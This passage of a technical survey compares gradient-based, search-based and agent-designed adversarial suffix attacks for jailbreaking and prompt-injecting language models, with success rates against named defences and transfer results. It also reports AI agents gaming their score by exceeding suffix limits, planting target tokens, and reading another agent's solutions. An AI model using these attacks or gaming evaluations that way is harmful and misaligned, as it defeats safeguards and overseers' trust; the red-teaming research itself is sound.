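This result comes from one task with a one-word target and may not hold for jailbreaks with longer targets. The large batch size of 512 also makes it less surprising. If 1% of random swaps and 3% of shortlisted swaps brought a worthwhile improvement, a batch of 512 random swaps would contain about five of these, with a 0.6% chance of containing none. A batch of 32 would contain none 72% of the time with random swaps, but only 38% with shortlisted ones. By this reasoning, the gradient should help most when each step tests only a few swaps.

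Pandya and colleagues attribute the gradient's poor performance to the loss and propose a new one. Their attack, ASTRA, first searches for tokens that make the model direct its attention to the planted instruction, giving most weight to the attention heads that most affect the target's probability. It then runs ordinary GCG from the result. With 25 adversarial tokens, the success rate rose from 32.5% to 57.5% on a defended Llama 3 8B and from 57.5% to 77.5% on a defended Mistral 7B, in tests with 40 examples. The new loss clearly helped, but ASTRA still uses the gradient to shortlist candidates, so these results don't show whether the new loss has a more informative gradient or whether random candidates would have benefited just as much.

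### Attacks that never compute the model's gradient

Random search, which Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion used for jailbreaks in 2024, is the simplest alternative. It changes some of the suffix at random and keeps the change if the target opening becomes more likely. It needs the model's scores for a few tokens but not the weights. The random version of GCG in Pandya and colleagues' test works similarly but tries 512 changes before choosing one.

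*Jailbreaking LLMs Without Gradients or Priors* (January 2026) describes a more elaborate version called RAILS, for "random iterative local search". It alters the best string found so far, scores the variants using the model's logits and keeps a history of candidates. Its loss includes a penalty for departing from the target, so it jumps whenever the most likely token changes. RAILS can use these jumps because it only compares loss values, but a gradient method could make little use of them because the slope between jumps contains no information about them.

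Beam search builds the prompt from left to right. It extends each of a set of partial prompts with tokens to which the model assigns high probability, then keeps the extensions with the lowest loss. One forward pass both scores a prompt and supplies candidates for its next token. Cardoso and colleagues compared beam search with GCG on 486 internal features, with runs of about 80 seconds. GCG found the stronger prompt for 56% of the features and beam search for 44%. GCG did better on features from the model's early layers, while beam search did slightly better on those from the last layers.

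GCG and beam search also tended to fail on different features. ADAPT starts with beam search, then alternates between gradient-based swaps and swaps to which the model assigns high probability. It beat GCG on 70% of features and beam search on 84%. The gradient therefore added something that beam search lacked, but candidates chosen without the gradient made up for many of its failures.

*Elicitation without Backpropagation* (Baker, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) still uses a gradient to search for prompts, but the gradient does not pass through the model. The method assumes that a model treats a prompt as evidence about which hidden process is generating the text, and then continues as that process would. This assumption held approximately by design in the experiments, because the researchers trained small transformers on sequences from simple random processes. They sampled from each model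 once to find out which processes it treated as possible. They could then work out which prompt would point to a process with the desired output, without running the model again. With six-token prompts, the method did much better than GCG on one of the two models, but GCG was level or ahead on the other. GCG was also level or ahead on one of the tasks with 50-token prompts. The method is far from usable on large language models, because their hidden processes have no such simple description.

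### Twelve defences and four kinds of attacker

The broadest evidence comes from *The Attacker Moves Second*, published in October 2025. Nasr and colleagues describe all their automated attacks as the same loop, which proposes prompts, scores them, selects the best and updates the method of proposing. The attacks differ mainly in what makes the proposals:

- **Gradient.** The attack estimates gradients in embedding space and converts the result back into tokens.
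- **Reinforcement learning.** A language model writes candidate prompts, and training adjusts its weights to make high-scoring prompts more likely.
- **Search.** A genetic algorithm keeps the best prompts, and a language model suggests variations on them.
- **People.** More than 500 participants attacked the defences in an online competition.

The reinforcement learning attack also follows a gradient, but with respect to the attacking model's weights. The attack needs only a score from the target.

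For each of the 12 defences, the researchers chose the attack they expected to work best. The original papers on most of these defences had reported attack success rates close to zero.

| Defence | What it does | Attack | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | Marks or repeats the trusted text | Search | Above 95% |
| RPO | Adds an optimised protective prompt | Reinforcement learning | 98% |
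| RPO | Adds an optimised protective prompt | Gradient | 96% |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model against jailbreaks | Reinforcement learning | 100% |
| StruQ | Trains the model to ignore injections | Reinforcement learning | 100% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model to ignore injections | Search | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Filters suspicious text | Search | Above 90% |
| PIGuard | Filters suspicious text | Search | 71% |
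| Data Sentinel | Checks whether the text disrupts a hidden task | Reinforcement learning | Over 80% accuracy on the attacker's task |
| MELON | Compares the model's actions in two runs | Search | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the defence |

The table supports the researchers' main conclusion, that tests against fixed or weak attacks had made these defences look much stronger than they were. It is less useful for comparing kinds of attack, because it includes a gradient result for only one defence, RPO, where the gradient attack was almost level with reinforcement learning. For the other defences, the researchers judged in advance that another method would work better. They consider gradient attacks on text "still unreliable" because the space of prompts is vast and a small change in wording can have a large and unpredictable effect.

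Results from other studies are consistent with this, although the set-ups differ. Pandya and colleagues report a success rate of about 60% for GCG against StruQ, while reinforcement learning succeeded in every case. Against a Llama 3 model with circuit breakers, Geisler and colleagues' REINFORCE-based version of GCG reached 23%, while reinforcement learning reached 100% in Nasr and colleagues' test of the same defence.

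The prompts that succeeded were mostly readable text. Many injections presented the attacker's task as something the model had to do before it could finish the user's. Such a prompt is hard to find by changing one token at a time, because the first few words of a cover story may not affect the loss until the rest is in place. A language model can propose the whole story at once. Readable prompts are also harder to filter than GCG's strings, since they can look like ordinary notes or company policies.

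On a selected subset of scenarios and defences, the search attack succeeded 69% of the time, while the human testers as a group succeeded every time. A scenario counted as broken if any participant broke it, and the study did not give the two sides equal time or money. The comparison shows that successful prompts existed where the automated search had found none, but not that a typical person is a stronger attacker than the search.

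In research on images, by contrast, Nasr and colleagues note that simple gradient methods break defences far more effectively than any person could. These methods can fail when a defence obfuscates its gradients, but an image attacker can usually repair the gradient and then take steps small enough for it to be accurate. An attacker who has to swap whole tokens can't take such small steps.

### Tuned gradient attacks

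How well gradient attacks work depends on which one is used. GCG with its default settings is a weak version of the method, and work published since October 2025 has widened the gap between it and stronger versions. *TAO-Attack* and an earlier GCG variant both scored 100% on Llama 2 when they started from a suffix optimised on an easier request. With an ordinary fixed starting suffix, *TAO-Attack* scored 92% and the earlier variant 68%. In *Claudini*, AI agents redesigned the attack algorithms and found stronger ones. The next section covers that result alongside training techniques.

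Most of the improvement comes from parts of the attack other than the gradient. In the *TAO-Attack* experiments on Llama 2, the better ranking of swaps raised the success rate from 55% to 65%. The rate then rose to 100% when a loss that penalises refusals replaced the target that made the model call its answer harmful. In the MAGIC experiments, starting from a suffix that had worked on an easier request raised the success rate of ordinary GCG from 54% to 68% and cut the average number of steps from 510 to 64. A random search could use the same loss and starting point.

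*Breadth Beats Depth* keeps the GCG-style optimiser but divides the computation into many short searches, continuing only from selected suffixes. Cardoso and colleagues' results suggest why this could help. When they ran GCG several times from the same starting prompt, the gap between the best and worst final activation was typically 20% of the highest activation found in ordinary text. A single long run therefore depends heavily on luck, and using more runs reduces that dependence.

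On the older open models, tuned gradient attacks also clearly outperformed attacks written by language models. In Xu and colleagues' comparison on Llama 2, TAP succeeded on 4% of requests and PAIR, a similar method, on 10%, both far below even ordinary GCG. In Hofer and colleagues' prompt injection tests, however, TAP beat GCG with GPT-5 writing its prompts. The tasks differ, but part of the change probably comes from the stronger language model, which proposes better prompts, while GCG's first-order estimate of a token swap's effect is no more accurate than before.

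## Training techniques reused in prompt search

Researchers have borrowed methods that speed up or stabilise training and used them in prompt search, which also follows a gradient. They have to adapt these methods because Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), a prompt search algorithm, swaps whole tokens and has no learning rate to lower.

### Momentum

In training, momentum averages gradients over many minibatches so that their noise partly cancels. Zhang and Wei (2024), in *Boosting Jailbreak Attack with Momentum*, add the same kind of average to GCG and call the result MAC. With gₜ for the gradient with respect to the suffix's one-hot vectors at step t, MAC computes

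m ← μm + (1 − μ)gₜ

and shortlists the tokens with the most negative entries in m. The exact tests stay the same, so momentum affects which swaps the search tries but not how it chooses among them. With μ = 0.6, the current gradient has a weight of 0.4, the previous one 0.24 and the one before that 0.144. The older gradients belong to suffixes that the search has since changed, so they are partly out of date.

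MAC, which adds momentum to GCG, gained little over GCG when optimising a prompt for a single request, where there is no minibatch noise. Zhang and Wei attacked Vicuna 7B on 100 requests, optimising for each separately with only 20 steps, and counted any reply without a stock refusal phrase as a success. GCG succeeded on 75.0% of requests. MAC succeeded on 76.0% to 76.6% with a momentum coefficient μ between 0.2 and 0.6, a gain smaller than the variation between its repeated runs, and on 72.4% with μ = 0.8.

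Momentum helped more when one suffix was optimised for 20 requests. The algorithm takes the requests one at a time, so the gradient varies between steps as it does between minibatches. Suppose the gradient entry for "milk" alternates between −2.5 on one request and +2 on another, while the entry for "leaf" is −1 on both. On the first request, the plain gradient ranks "milk" above "leaf", although "milk" raises the loss on the second. With μ = 0.6, the average for "milk" eventually alternates between −0.81 and +0.31, while the average for "leaf" settles at −1, so "leaf" then ranks first at every step.

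In this setting, average success rose from 38.1% to 48.6% on Vicuna and from 58.7% to 61.9% on Mistral. This is modest evidence, because the Vicuna figures varied a lot depending on which 20 requests were chosen (standard deviations of 9 and 15 points). An attacker can also remove the noise directly by averaging the loss over all the requests at every step, as *Breadth Beats Depth* does, but each exact test then requires one model run per request.

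### A better start and larger steps

Fine-tuning takes little compute compared with pretraining because it starts from weights that already work for related tasks. GCG usually starts from a meaningless string, such as a row of exclamation marks. In *Improved Techniques for Optimization-Based Jailbreaking on Large Language Models*, Jia, Pang and colleagues (2024) instead start from a suffix they have already optimised for an easier request.

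I-GCG can change several tokens per step, which brings it a little closer to training, where every step changes every weight. Like GCG, it first tests single-token swaps. It takes the seven with the lowest exact loss and merges them cumulatively, so that the first candidate contains the best swap, the second contains the best two, and so on. It then tests all seven candidates and keeps the best.

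In the four-word example from the section on GCG, no single swap from "milk cup" lowers the loss, so GCG needs two steps to reach the best suffix, "leaf milk". The two best single swaps give "leaf cup" and "milk milk", and merging them reaches "leaf milk" in one step. Merging can fail because the search tested each swap separately, but the first merged candidate contains only the best single swap, so the result is never worse than making that swap alone.

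Li and colleagues, who developed MAGIC, object that merging requires extra loss evaluations. But seven more evaluations add only about 1% to the 512 per step in GCG's original setup.

I-GCG's third change is a target in which the model calls its own answer harmful. Jia and colleagues tested the changes separately on Llama 2 with 50 requests:

| Change to GCG | Success rate | Average steps |
|---|---|---|
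| None | 54% | 510 |
| New target | 82% | 955 |
| Merged swaps | 72% | 418 |
| Suffix from an easier request | 68% | 64 |
| All three | 100% | 55 |

The new target raised the success rate most but slowed the search, while starting from a suffix found for an easy request saved the most steps. Finding that suffix takes a separate search, but the attacker can reuse it for all the other requests. Jia and colleagues did not test starting from a suffix found for a hard request, so their experiment does not show that the first request has to be easy.

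The gains may also depend on the task. *Breadth Beats Depth* optimised one suffix for 20 requests on Llama 2 and then tested it on 200. I-GCG's suffix succeeded on 29.8% of the 200 requests, compared with 43.7% for ordinary GCG's.

### Scaling gradients inside the network

Each attention or feed-forward module in a transformer computes a correction and adds it to the vector z that it received:

z′ = z + R(z)

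A skip connection carries z forward unchanged. Skip connections make deep networks easier to train because the error signal can travel back along them without shrinking at every layer.

If a residual module takes a single number z and outputs z + R(z), backpropagation multiplies the error signal by 1 + R′, where the 1 comes from the skip connection. In *Improved Generation of Adversarial Examples Against Safety-aligned LLMs*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2024) use 1 + γR′ instead, with γ = 0.5. They call this method LSGM and took the idea from attacks on image classifiers. It deliberately makes the gradient inaccurate but doesn't change the forward pass, so the loss computed for each candidate is still exact.

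LSGM multiplies the gradient by γ at each module, so it gives a route through k modules a weight of γᵏ. With γ = 0.5, a route through ten modules counts about a thousandth as much as in the true gradient. LSGM therefore favours routes through the fewest modules. Every route includes at least one, because a suffix can affect the reply only through attention.

On Llama 2 7B, LSGM raised GCG's success rate from 38% to 62%, as measured by HarmBench's judge. When Li and colleagues scaled down the skip connections instead, the success rate fell to 0%. They found that in most parts of the network, the gradient through the module pointed partly against the gradient through the skip connection, so the two tended to cancel.

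In another test, replacing one branch's output with its value for a slightly different prompt changed the loss much more for the skip connection than for the module. This difference is less informative than it seems because the skip connection carries everything the earlier layers computed, while the module adds only one correction.

These tests used 20 candidates per step and took about three minutes per request. GCG with its original 512 candidates took 85 minutes and reached only 44%. This fits the previous section's argument that gradient quality matters most when each step tests only a few swaps.

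Li and colleagues' second technique, LILA, replaces the gradient at one token's vector in a middle layer with a direction based on how that vector has moved since the search began, so it uses the history of the search somewhat as momentum does. LILA alone reached 59%, and both techniques together reached 68%. *On the Adversarial Transferability of Generalized "Skip Connections"* (2024) also added gradient scaling to GCG, with a milder γ of 0.8, and reported higher success on all the models tested.

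### Schedules and restarts

Developers lower the learning rate late in training to reduce the effect of noise. In prompt search, an attacker can instead sample less widely by lowering the temperature T. If a token's probability is proportional to exp(S/T), where S is its score, a token scoring 1.0 is 1.6 times as likely as one scoring 0.8 when T is 0.4, but 12 times as likely when T is 0.08. One of the AI agents in *Claudini* lowered the temperature during each search. With this schedule and 26 rounds of tuning, the training loss fell from 1.84 to 1.19, though these figures do not separate the effect of the schedule from that of the tuning.

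An attacker can reduce the effect of luck by restarting the search several times and keeping the best suffix. Li and colleagues ran GCG ten times on Llama 2, each time looking for one suffix that would work on many requests. The worst suffix succeeded on 0.4% of new requests and the best on 55.8%. With a fixed compute budget, however, more runs mean fewer steps in each.

BOSS, the method in *Breadth Beats Depth*, has a budget of 500 steps. It runs ten searches of 30 steps each, selects four of the resulting suffixes, and continues each for another 50 steps. Developers do something similar when they try many training settings briefly and give more computation only to the promising ones.

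BOSS first discards suffixes that reach a low loss on too few requests, then ranks the rest by a weighted sum of the average loss and the loss on the hardest half of the requests. If it used the average loss alone, the search could keep lowering the loss on requests where the suffix already works and neglect the others.

On Llama 2, BOSS raised GCG's success rate from 43.7% to 78.7%. Much of this gain came from the selection rule. Using average loss to choose which searches to continue lowered success to 65.2%, and using it to choose the final suffix lowered success to 55.0%. The paper gives no figure for many short searches with average loss at both stages, which would isolate the effect of running many searches. In a separate test with the same budget of 500 steps, starting with several searches generally worked better than starting with one, but the benefit often peaked at about ten.

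The search time fell from 471 minutes to 195. The number of steps was the same, so the reduction must have another cause, perhaps running short searches in parallel. A second set of results, on Yi 1.5 9B, shows a rise from 70.5% to 81.0%, but its caption describes the standard deviations as placeholders, so these numbers are less trustworthy.

### Attack algorithms written by AI agents

*Claudini*, first published in March 2026, left the choice and combination of techniques to AI agents. The main agent, Claude Opus 4.6 running in Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, had the code and results of more than 30 published attacks. In each round, it used the earlier results to write a new algorithm that searches for adversarial suffixes, then ran the algorithm on a cluster.

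The main task was to find 15 tokens that make a model output ten randomly chosen tokens. Random targets have no meaning for an algorithm to exploit, so the loss measures only how well the algorithm optimises. Every algorithm could use up to 10¹⁷ arithmetic operations per target. For a model with 7 billion parameters, that is roughly 300,000 forward passes, a little more than the 256,000 candidate tests in a full run of GCG.

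For comparison, the researchers tuned 25 of the published attacks with Optuna, a program that searches for good settings, giving each attack 100 trials. The agent had 100 experiments in total. These are the losses on Qwen2.5 7B, where the test targets are ones that the designers never saw:

| Designer of the algorithm | Training loss | Test loss |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.12 | 0.26 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 0.28 | 0.24 |
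| GPT-5.5 | 1.06 | 2.10 |
| GLM-5.1 | 1.89 | 3.64 |
| People (GCG with LSGM), tuned by Optuna | 1.70 | 2.45 |
| People (GCG with LSGM), default settings | 3.78 | 4.02 |

The loss is an average per token, so a loss of 0.26 corresponds to a typical probability of 77% for each target token, and a loss of 2.45 to 9%. Kimi's algorithm matched Claude's, but GLM's did worse than the tuned baseline, so using an agent does not guarantee an improvement.

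The researchers then tested the algorithms on a prompt injection task that no agent had designed them for. The target, Meta-SecAlign-70B, is trained to ignore instructions in untrusted text, and the attack had to make it print "Hacked". The best algorithms from Claude and Kimi succeeded in all 50 cases, while the strongest tuned baseline succeeded in 82%. The first version of the paper reported 56% for the best baseline. On the 8-billion-parameter version of the model, Kimi's best algorithm reached 92% and Claude's reached 84%.

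The 100% figure comes from attacks that fed token numbers directly to the model. The search did not ensure that a suffix, once written out as text, would turn back into the same tokens, so some suffixes might fail if an attacker planted them in a web page. In a separate run, agent-designed algorithms also outperformed the published attacks against an open-weight safety filter from OpenAI.

### Which ingredients won

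Claude's best algorithms build on ADC, a continuous relaxation that narrows each position to a single token as the search gets closer to the target. Claude added a milder form of LSGM's gradient scaling and tuned the settings. Kimi arrived at the same combination in a separate run.

One Claude algorithm and Kimi's algorithm also cut the number of parallel searches from ADC's default of 16, to six and eight respectively. This left more steps for each search, so here too adding parallel searches helps only up to a point.

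ADC averages the loss over its parallel searches, which divides each search's gradient by the number of searches. Changing that number therefore also changes the effective learning rate. Claude replaced the average with a sum, which let it adjust the number of searches and the learning rate separately.

Sign descent did badly when Claude used it in place of ADC's steps. The loss was 10.65, not much better than the 11.9 from guessing uniformly among Qwen's roughly 150,000 tokens. One likely reason is that a sign step moves every token's weight by the same amount, however small its gradient, so the few tokens that matter don't stand out. Claude tried this variant only once and didn't tune it, so the result doesn't rule out using sign descent on a relaxation.

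Most of the versions only changed settings, and most of the structural changes combined published ideas. The researchers found the most original ideas in methods for handling a search that has stopped improving, such as randomly replacing tokens. The best algorithm of this type had a loss of 0.37, which was worse than careful recombination achieved in this run.

Without the library, the best training loss rose from 0.12 to 2.12, which is worse than the 1.70 that Optuna achieved by tuning a published attack. The agents apparently relied more on years of human work than on methods they invented.

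### How the agents gamed the score

Agents can lower the training loss without improving the algorithm. In the run against the safety filter, Claude made real progress for about 95 versions. It then lengthened the suffix beyond the limit, searched for lucky random seeds, and started each search from the best suffix of the previous one. The training loss fell below 0.1, but the algorithms did no better on new requests.

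Within eight attempts, GPT-5.5 found a shortcut. Because the suffix was longer than the target, the agent could put the target tokens into the starting suffix, which made the model likely to repeat them. The test loss was 0.04, the lowest of all, but on Meta-SecAlign the algorithm did worse than the tuned baseline. The researchers excluded the algorithm and told the agent not to use the trick. In a run that started from only GCG, GPT-5.5 found that a Claude run was using the same processors, read Claude's solutions and tried to build on them. The researchers stopped the run and resumed it from an earlier point.

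Jia and colleagues also start from an old suffix in I-GCG. This is a legitimate way for an attacker to save work, but in a comparison with a fixed budget it hides the computation used to find the old suffix. Held-out tests revealed the failure to generalise in these cases, but people had to read the code to find out what the agents had done.

### What tuning does to comparisons

*Claudini* also tested the published techniques on equal terms, with the same loss, suffix length and computation. The table gives the average test loss over five models:

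| Method | Default settings | Tuned |
|---|---|---|
| GCG | 4.43 | 3.26 |
| GCG with momentum (MAC) | 3.85 | 2.74 |
| GCG with merged swaps | 3.88 | 3.20 |
| GCG with LSGM | 3.23 | 2.97 |
| GCG with LSGM and LILA | 3.43 | 2.51 |
| *TAO-Attack*'s ranking of swaps | 3.26 | 3.46 |
| ADC | 4.47 | 6.03 |
| Best Claude-designed algorithm | – | 1.85 |

Tuned GCG performs about as well as the best published method does with default settings. A researcher who tunes a new attack and compares it with untuned GCG could therefore report a large improvement even if the new idea contributed nothing. With default settings, *TAO-Attack*'s ranking clearly beats GCG, but after tuning it falls slightly behind. *Claudini* recommends that researchers compare new attacks with tuned baselines or put the same effort into tuning both.

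Optuna's tuning used only Qwen2.5 7B, while Claude worked on three of the five models, so some of Claude's advantage may come from having more varied models to learn from. Tuning improved ADC's loss on Qwen from 8.62 to 5.24 but worsened it on Llama 2 from 6.63 to 10.89. Claude's algorithm still did worse than tuned GCG on Llama 2, one of the models it was developed on, with a loss of 4.49 compared with 3.05.

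The table also provides little evidence about jailbreaks. To make the comparison fair, the researchers removed components designed for jailbreaking, such as penalties for refusals and judges that score whole answers. A method that ranks low on random tokens may still be good at getting a model to comply.

### Agent-driven attacks as a minimum standard

*Claudini* argues that a defence must withstand at least the attacks that agents design before its developers can credibly claim it is robust. This extends Nasr and colleagues' case for adaptive attacks. A fixed attack with default settings can fail for reasons unrelated to the defence, and an agent can look for those reasons without taking up months of an expert's time. The agents ran on ordinary subscriptions costing between $20 and $200, plus five data-centre processors.

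*AutoRISE* (2026), which uses an agent to rewrite whole attack programs, also supports this. The resulting strategies worked across five families of models. Giving the agent a library of strategies worked better than letting it adjust only settings, and letting it rewrite the program worked better still. That comparison used only one model, GPT-4.1, and closed models as judges.

A practical objection to using "withstands agents" as a standard is that the result depends on the agent, the number of experiments, the library and how closely people watch for gaming. GLM-5.1 would have been a weaker test than Optuna, and a defence that passes this year might fail against next year's agents. A useful claim would have to state all these conditions, and the Llama 2 result suggests also running tuned standard attacks.

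The algorithms in *Claudini* also need the model's gradients, so outsiders can't use them on a closed model. They don't test a defence against the readable cover stories that worked best for Nasr and colleagues, whose search attack had already broken a version of the same SecAlign defence without gradients. A defence that passes this kind of test could still be vulnerable to those attacks. However, *Claudini* calls the test a minimum, and failing it does demonstrate a weakness.

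Because the agents depend on the library of published attacks, they may have little to recombine against a new type of defence, and their failure would then be weak evidence that the defence is robust. The researchers expect later agents to do better and describe their results as a lower bound. They suggest that the set-up limited the agents, because each experiment was a full attack run, whereas a person would also try half-formed ideas and examine why they fail.

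Defensive research offers more encouraging evidence of how much agents can do without guidance. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 develop training methods against ten problems, including deception and jailbreaks. The agents' best methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours each, and starting the agents from human ideas did not improve their results. These findings are consistent with the library result because the agents could search the literature themselves.

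## Transfer to other requests and other models

A gradient attack on a closed model depends on transfer from an open one. An attacker saves a lot of computation if one suffix works on many requests. Researchers call a suffix universal if it works on requests it was not optimised for. The evidence that suffixes transfer to new requests is much stronger than the evidence that they transfer to new models.

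### Training a suffix

To find a universal suffix, an attacker minimises the summed token-forcing loss over a set of training requests xⱼ, each with its own target opening yⱼ:

min over s of Σⱼ −ln p(yⱼ | xⱼ, s)

The attacker can then test the suffix on held-out requests, just as developers test a trained model on held-out data. A much lower success rate on the held-out requests would indicate overfitting. A suffix has little room to memorise its training requests, since 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000 hold only about 300 bits.

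Zou and colleagues adapted Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG) to this problem in three ways:

1. The algorithm clips each request's gradient to unit norm, adds the gradients up, and shortlists tokens by the total.
2. It tests every candidate suffix on all the current requests and keeps the one with the lowest summed loss.
3. It starts with a single request and adds the next one only when the suffix works on all the earlier ones. Zou and colleagues found that this gave better results than using every request from the start.

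Clipping stops one request from dominating the shortlist. Suppose the gradient entries for "milk" and "leaf" are (−8, 6) on one request and (0.6, −0.8) on each of two others. The plain sum is (−6.8, 4.4), which favours "milk", although "milk" is predicted to help with only one request. Clipping scales the first gradient to length 1, giving (−0.8, 0.6). The sum becomes (0.4, −1.0), which favours "leaf". The exact tests still use the full losses, so clipping affects only which swaps the search considers.

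With 25 requests, testing 512 candidates takes 12,800 runs of the model per step. The attacker can also sum the losses over several models. If the models share a tokeniser, the attacker can add their gradients too, because each gradient entry refers to the same token in every model.

### Success on new requests

In 2023, Zou and colleagues optimised one suffix for each of two models on 25 requests and tested it on 100 others. The suffix for Vicuna 7B worked on all the training requests and 98% of the held-out ones, and the suffix for Llama 2 7B worked on 88% and 84%. Neither suffix had overfitted much to its training requests.

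These results depend on a good optimisation run. *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal* (Meade, Patel and Reddy, 2024) reports a replication with three suffixes per model. Success rates on held-out requests averaged 76% on Vicuna and 38% on Llama 2, with standard deviations of about 20 points. The best suffixes reached 93% and 60%.

A suffix can be universal even if it was optimised on only one request. In *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025) made 1,200 suffixes for Gemma 2 2B, each for a single request, and tried them on 741 requests. Most worked on more than 2% of the requests, and the strongest worked on between 20% and 60%. This fits the earlier finding that the best of 50 single-request suffixes worked on 92% of requests to Llama 2.

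Ben-Tov and colleagues also compared ten runs that each optimised a suffix for one request with a single run on all ten requests, which takes about the same computation. They made this comparison three times per model. The best single-request suffix beat the jointly optimised one all three times on Qwen2.5 1.5B, twice on Llama 3.1 8B and never on Gemma 2. An attacker with a fixed amount of computation may therefore do as well by making many single-request suffixes and keeping the best.

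Training a suffix on more requests still helps on some models. *A Closer Look at Adversarial Suffix Learning for Jailbreaking LLMs* (2025) used a different loss and compared suffixes learned from one request with those learned from five. The share of suffixes in the most general group rose from 15% to 31% on Mistral, but only from 36% to 40% on Llama 2.

A suffix can transfer to requests unlike those it was optimised on. Meade and colleagues found that suffixes optimised on a standard set of harmful requests also worked on requests for hate speech and requests about controversial topics, at least on models whose safety training consisted only of imitating example answers. All the test requests were of similar length, however, so the suffixes might work less well on longer ones. *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* tested 10,000 suffixes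 on each of four models and found that similarity in meaning between the original and new requests explained less than 5% of the variation in success.

In prompt injection, the attacker may not know what the user will ask the agent to do. Hofer and colleagues therefore optimised adversarial tokens across 18 combinations of user task and malicious instruction. On Qwen3 4B, these tokens succeeded in 24.1% of attempts, about the same as tokens optimised for each case separately (23.0%). But success fell steeply when the agent worked in travel booking, a domain missing from the training set. Optimising across the combinations also took about 22 hours per run, compared with 1.5 hours for a single case.

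### The transfer results of 2023

Zou and colleagues next tried their suffixes on commercial models. They made two suffixes on Vicuna 7B and 13B, and a third on those two models plus two versions of Guanaco, another open chat model. They tested them on 388 new requests:

| Prompt | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude 2 | PaLM 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request alone | 1.8% | 8.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Request and an instruction to begin with "Sure, here's" | 5.7% | 13.1% | 0% | 0% |
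| Better of the two Vicuna suffixes | 34.3% | 34.5% | 0% | 31.7% |
| Vicuna and Guanaco suffix | 47.4% | 29.1% | 1.8% | 36.1% |
| All three suffixes joined together | 79.6% | 24.2% | 1.3% | 14.4% |
| At least one of these suffixes works | 86.6% | 46.9% | 2.1% | 66.0% |

The best-known figures are in the last row, but there the attacker had up to four attempts per request. For PaLM 2, the researchers also sampled eight replies to each prompt and counted a success if any reply complied. Joining the suffixes helped on GPT-3.5 but not on GPT-4, which often replied with a question about the long string's meaning.

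Optimising for longer did not always improve transfer. During the run on four open models, the suffix's success on commercial models rose in the first half of the 500 steps, while the loss fell quickly. In the second half, the loss levelled off and transfer declined. The suffix was apparently overfitting to the open models, even though it generalised well to new requests. Developers deal with a similar problem in model training by ending the run when the loss on held-out data begins to rise.

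### Transfer to later models

Researchers soon reported weaker transfer. In *On the Safety of Open-Sourced Large Language Models* (2023), suffixes made on Vicuna 7B lost much of their effect on other models. Meade and colleagues ran a larger test on 13 open models, using the same combinations of source models as Zou and colleagues. On average, adding the suffix did not raise the share of harmful replies from Gemma 7B, Llama 2 7B or one version of Starling 7B.

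These three models had all learned from preferences between answers, through RLHF or a related method. Models trained only to imitate good answers were much easier to attack, even when they refused plainly worded requests just as reliably. Suffixes also failed to transfer between the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2. This is weaker evidence against transfer than it seems, because suffixes optimised on the larger model mostly failed even there, raising its rate of harmful replies by only four percentage points.

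Hofer and colleagues avoided this problem by selecting injections that had worked on their source model, Qwen3 4B. They then tried them on seven other models:

| Model | Optimised for one case | Optimised for many cases |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B (source) | 61.3% | 47.5% |
| Qwen3 32B | 24.7% | 36.0% |
| Qwen3 235B | 24.4% | 29.6% |
| Qwen3 235B, reasoning version | 21.7% | 22.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.9% | 7.7% |
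| GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Below 2% | Below 2% |

Injections optimised for many cases kept about three quarters of their success when transferred to Qwen3 32B, while those optimised for a single case kept two fifths. Optimising for varied cases seems to make the tokens less specific to the source model as well.

Other studies found more transfer. Jeong and colleagues optimised tokens on Vicuna 7B for 50 requests, spreading them through the request, and tested them on GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They report success rates similar to or higher than those of 2023. *Stronger Universal and Transfer Attacks by Suppressing Refusals* used the loss term aimed at the refusal mechanism and reported success rates of 86% on GPT-3.5, 36% on GPT-4 and 22% on GPT-4o. In *Safeguarding Efficacy in Large Language Models* (2025), however, GCG suffixes succeeded on only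 15.5% of requests to GPT-3.5 and 17% of those to GPT-4, well below even the single-suffix rates of 2023.

The number of attempts explains some of the high success rates. *SALSA* (2026) tests generators, models that learn to write suffixes from examples made on open models. With 100 suffixes per request, two generators succeeded on 98% and 99% of requests to GPT-3.5. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, a 4% chance would be enough to reach 98%. On GPT-4o, the older generator succeeded on 22% of requests with 100 attempts each, or about 0.25% per attempt under the same assumption. Its success depended heavily on which models its training examples came from.

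Measured success rates also depend on how replies are judged. Tan and colleagues scored the same GCG attacks on Qwen2.5 0.5B in two ways. Checking how the reply began gave a success rate of 93.3%, while GPT-4o judged only 62.6% of the replies harmful. The problem is worse for transfer, because a suffix made for one model may make another give an irrelevant answer that contains no refusal. *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability* (Angell, Brinkmann and He, 2025) found that weak judges substantially overestimated transfer for this reason.

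Hofer and colleagues' software checked whether the agent had carried out the malicious action, so their results do not depend on a judge. These results are the clearest evidence that GCG strings made on a small open model rarely work on closed models from other developers. But they concern prompt injection using strings from one source model, and jailbreaks may transfer differently. The newest closed models in any of these tests date from 2025.

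### Did the open models learn from the closed ones?

Zou and colleagues suggested that their suffixes worked best on GPT-3.5 because Vicuna was partly a distilled copy of that model. Vicuna's developers had trained it on conversations with ChatGPT. Adversarial images were already known to transfer well between distilled copies of image classifiers. The researchers proposed testing their explanation by distilling other commercial models and checking whether transfer to them improved.

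Suffixes made on Llama models fine-tuned on Claude's outputs transferred better than suffixes from the other sources. But the published comparison averages over several commercial models, so it does not show whether the improvement was greatest on Claude.

Angell and colleagues ran an experiment close to the proposed test, with open models as the targets. In three pairs from different model families, they trained a "student" model on a "teacher" model's answers to 52,000 harmless instructions. They added the student's own refusals of harmful requests to the training data to preserve its safety training. GCG suffixes optimised on the distilled student worked better on the teacher than those optimised on the original student. The teacher had supplied no answers to harmful requests, so the student could not have directly copied a weakness in the teacher's refusals.

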